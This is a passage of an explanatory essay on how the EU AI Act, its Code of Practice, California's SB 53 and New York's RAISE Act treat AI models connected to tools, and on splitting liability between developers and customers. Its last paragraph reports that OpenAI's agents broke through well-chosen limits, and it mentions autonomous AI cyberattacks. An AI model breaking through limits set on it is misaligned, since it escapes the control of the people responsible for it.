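The clinic would have few duties as the provider of an ordinary system, mainly to make sure patients know they are dealing with an AI. The Act attaches heavier duties to certain purposes, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. If the clinic used a general assistant for that purpose, Article 25 would make the clinic the provider of a high-risk system. The clinic would need risk management, record-keeping and human oversight once those rules apply.

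Giving a model a shell or a payment interface doesn't trigger these duties by itself. An agent that holds all of a company's passwords could therefore face lighter rules than a narrow program for sorting patients. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not cover a European army that connected a model to a weapon.

Developers of the most capable models have separate duties under the Act, and can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show they meet them. The code's safety chapter treats a model's access to tools as a source of risk. Developers who sign it agree to test with harnesses and tools that match what realistic attackers could use, so a low score in one weak harness would not be enough. They must also consider how they expect customers to connect the model, including ways they know customers have connected similar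 models.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose duties on the companies that train the largest models, but not on customers who only add tools. Tools still matter under SB 53 because large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model could hardly carry out such an attack without tools. SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, an exemption that would probably cover much of what the Pentagon wanted to do with Claude.

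The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed outside tools more directly by requiring developers to test whether combining a model with other software could increase the risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

### Where the duty should fall

The party that connects a tool usually knows far more about it than the developer. A clinic, for example, can read its appointment tool's code, decide which records the assistant may open, and require a person to approve payments. If the law made Anthropic responsible for every connection, Anthropic would have to inspect its customers' software or refuse the customers it couldn't inspect. Small companies would suffer most, and Anthropic would gain more power over businesses that compete with it.

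On the other hand, the clinic can't examine how Anthropic trained Claude or run thousands of tests for dangerous behaviour. The developer can do both once for all its customers. It can also compare traffic from many accounts and withdraw a faulty model. It usually has more money to compensate victims, whereas a hobbyist whose agent causes $1 million of damage probably can't pay.

The duty to prevent harm should probably be divided between the developer and its customers according to who can do it with less work. If a fault in the model would take each of 10,000 customers two hours to guard against, or 20,000 hours in all, and the developer could fix it in 2,000, the developer should fix it. But if one clinic has given its assistant too much access, the clinic might correct this in an hour, while the developer might need days just to learn what the tool does. With an open-weight model, the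 developer has to carry out its duties before publishing the model, while it still has control.

The D.C. ruling makes it riskier to require developers to prevent dangerous connections. To comply, developers would have to cut off some customers and train their models to refuse some requests, and the government could treat the ability to do either as a supply-chain risk. A law that imposed such a requirement would need to protect developers that obey it.

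Responsibility is harder to assign for tools that an agent writes for itself, because nobody at the clinic chose them and Anthropic may not know they exist. In most cases the clinic should still be responsible, since it gave the agent the shell and the permissions that limit what any new program can do. The developer should bear more responsibility if its model breaks through well-chosen limits, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because an ordinary customer could not have tested for that.
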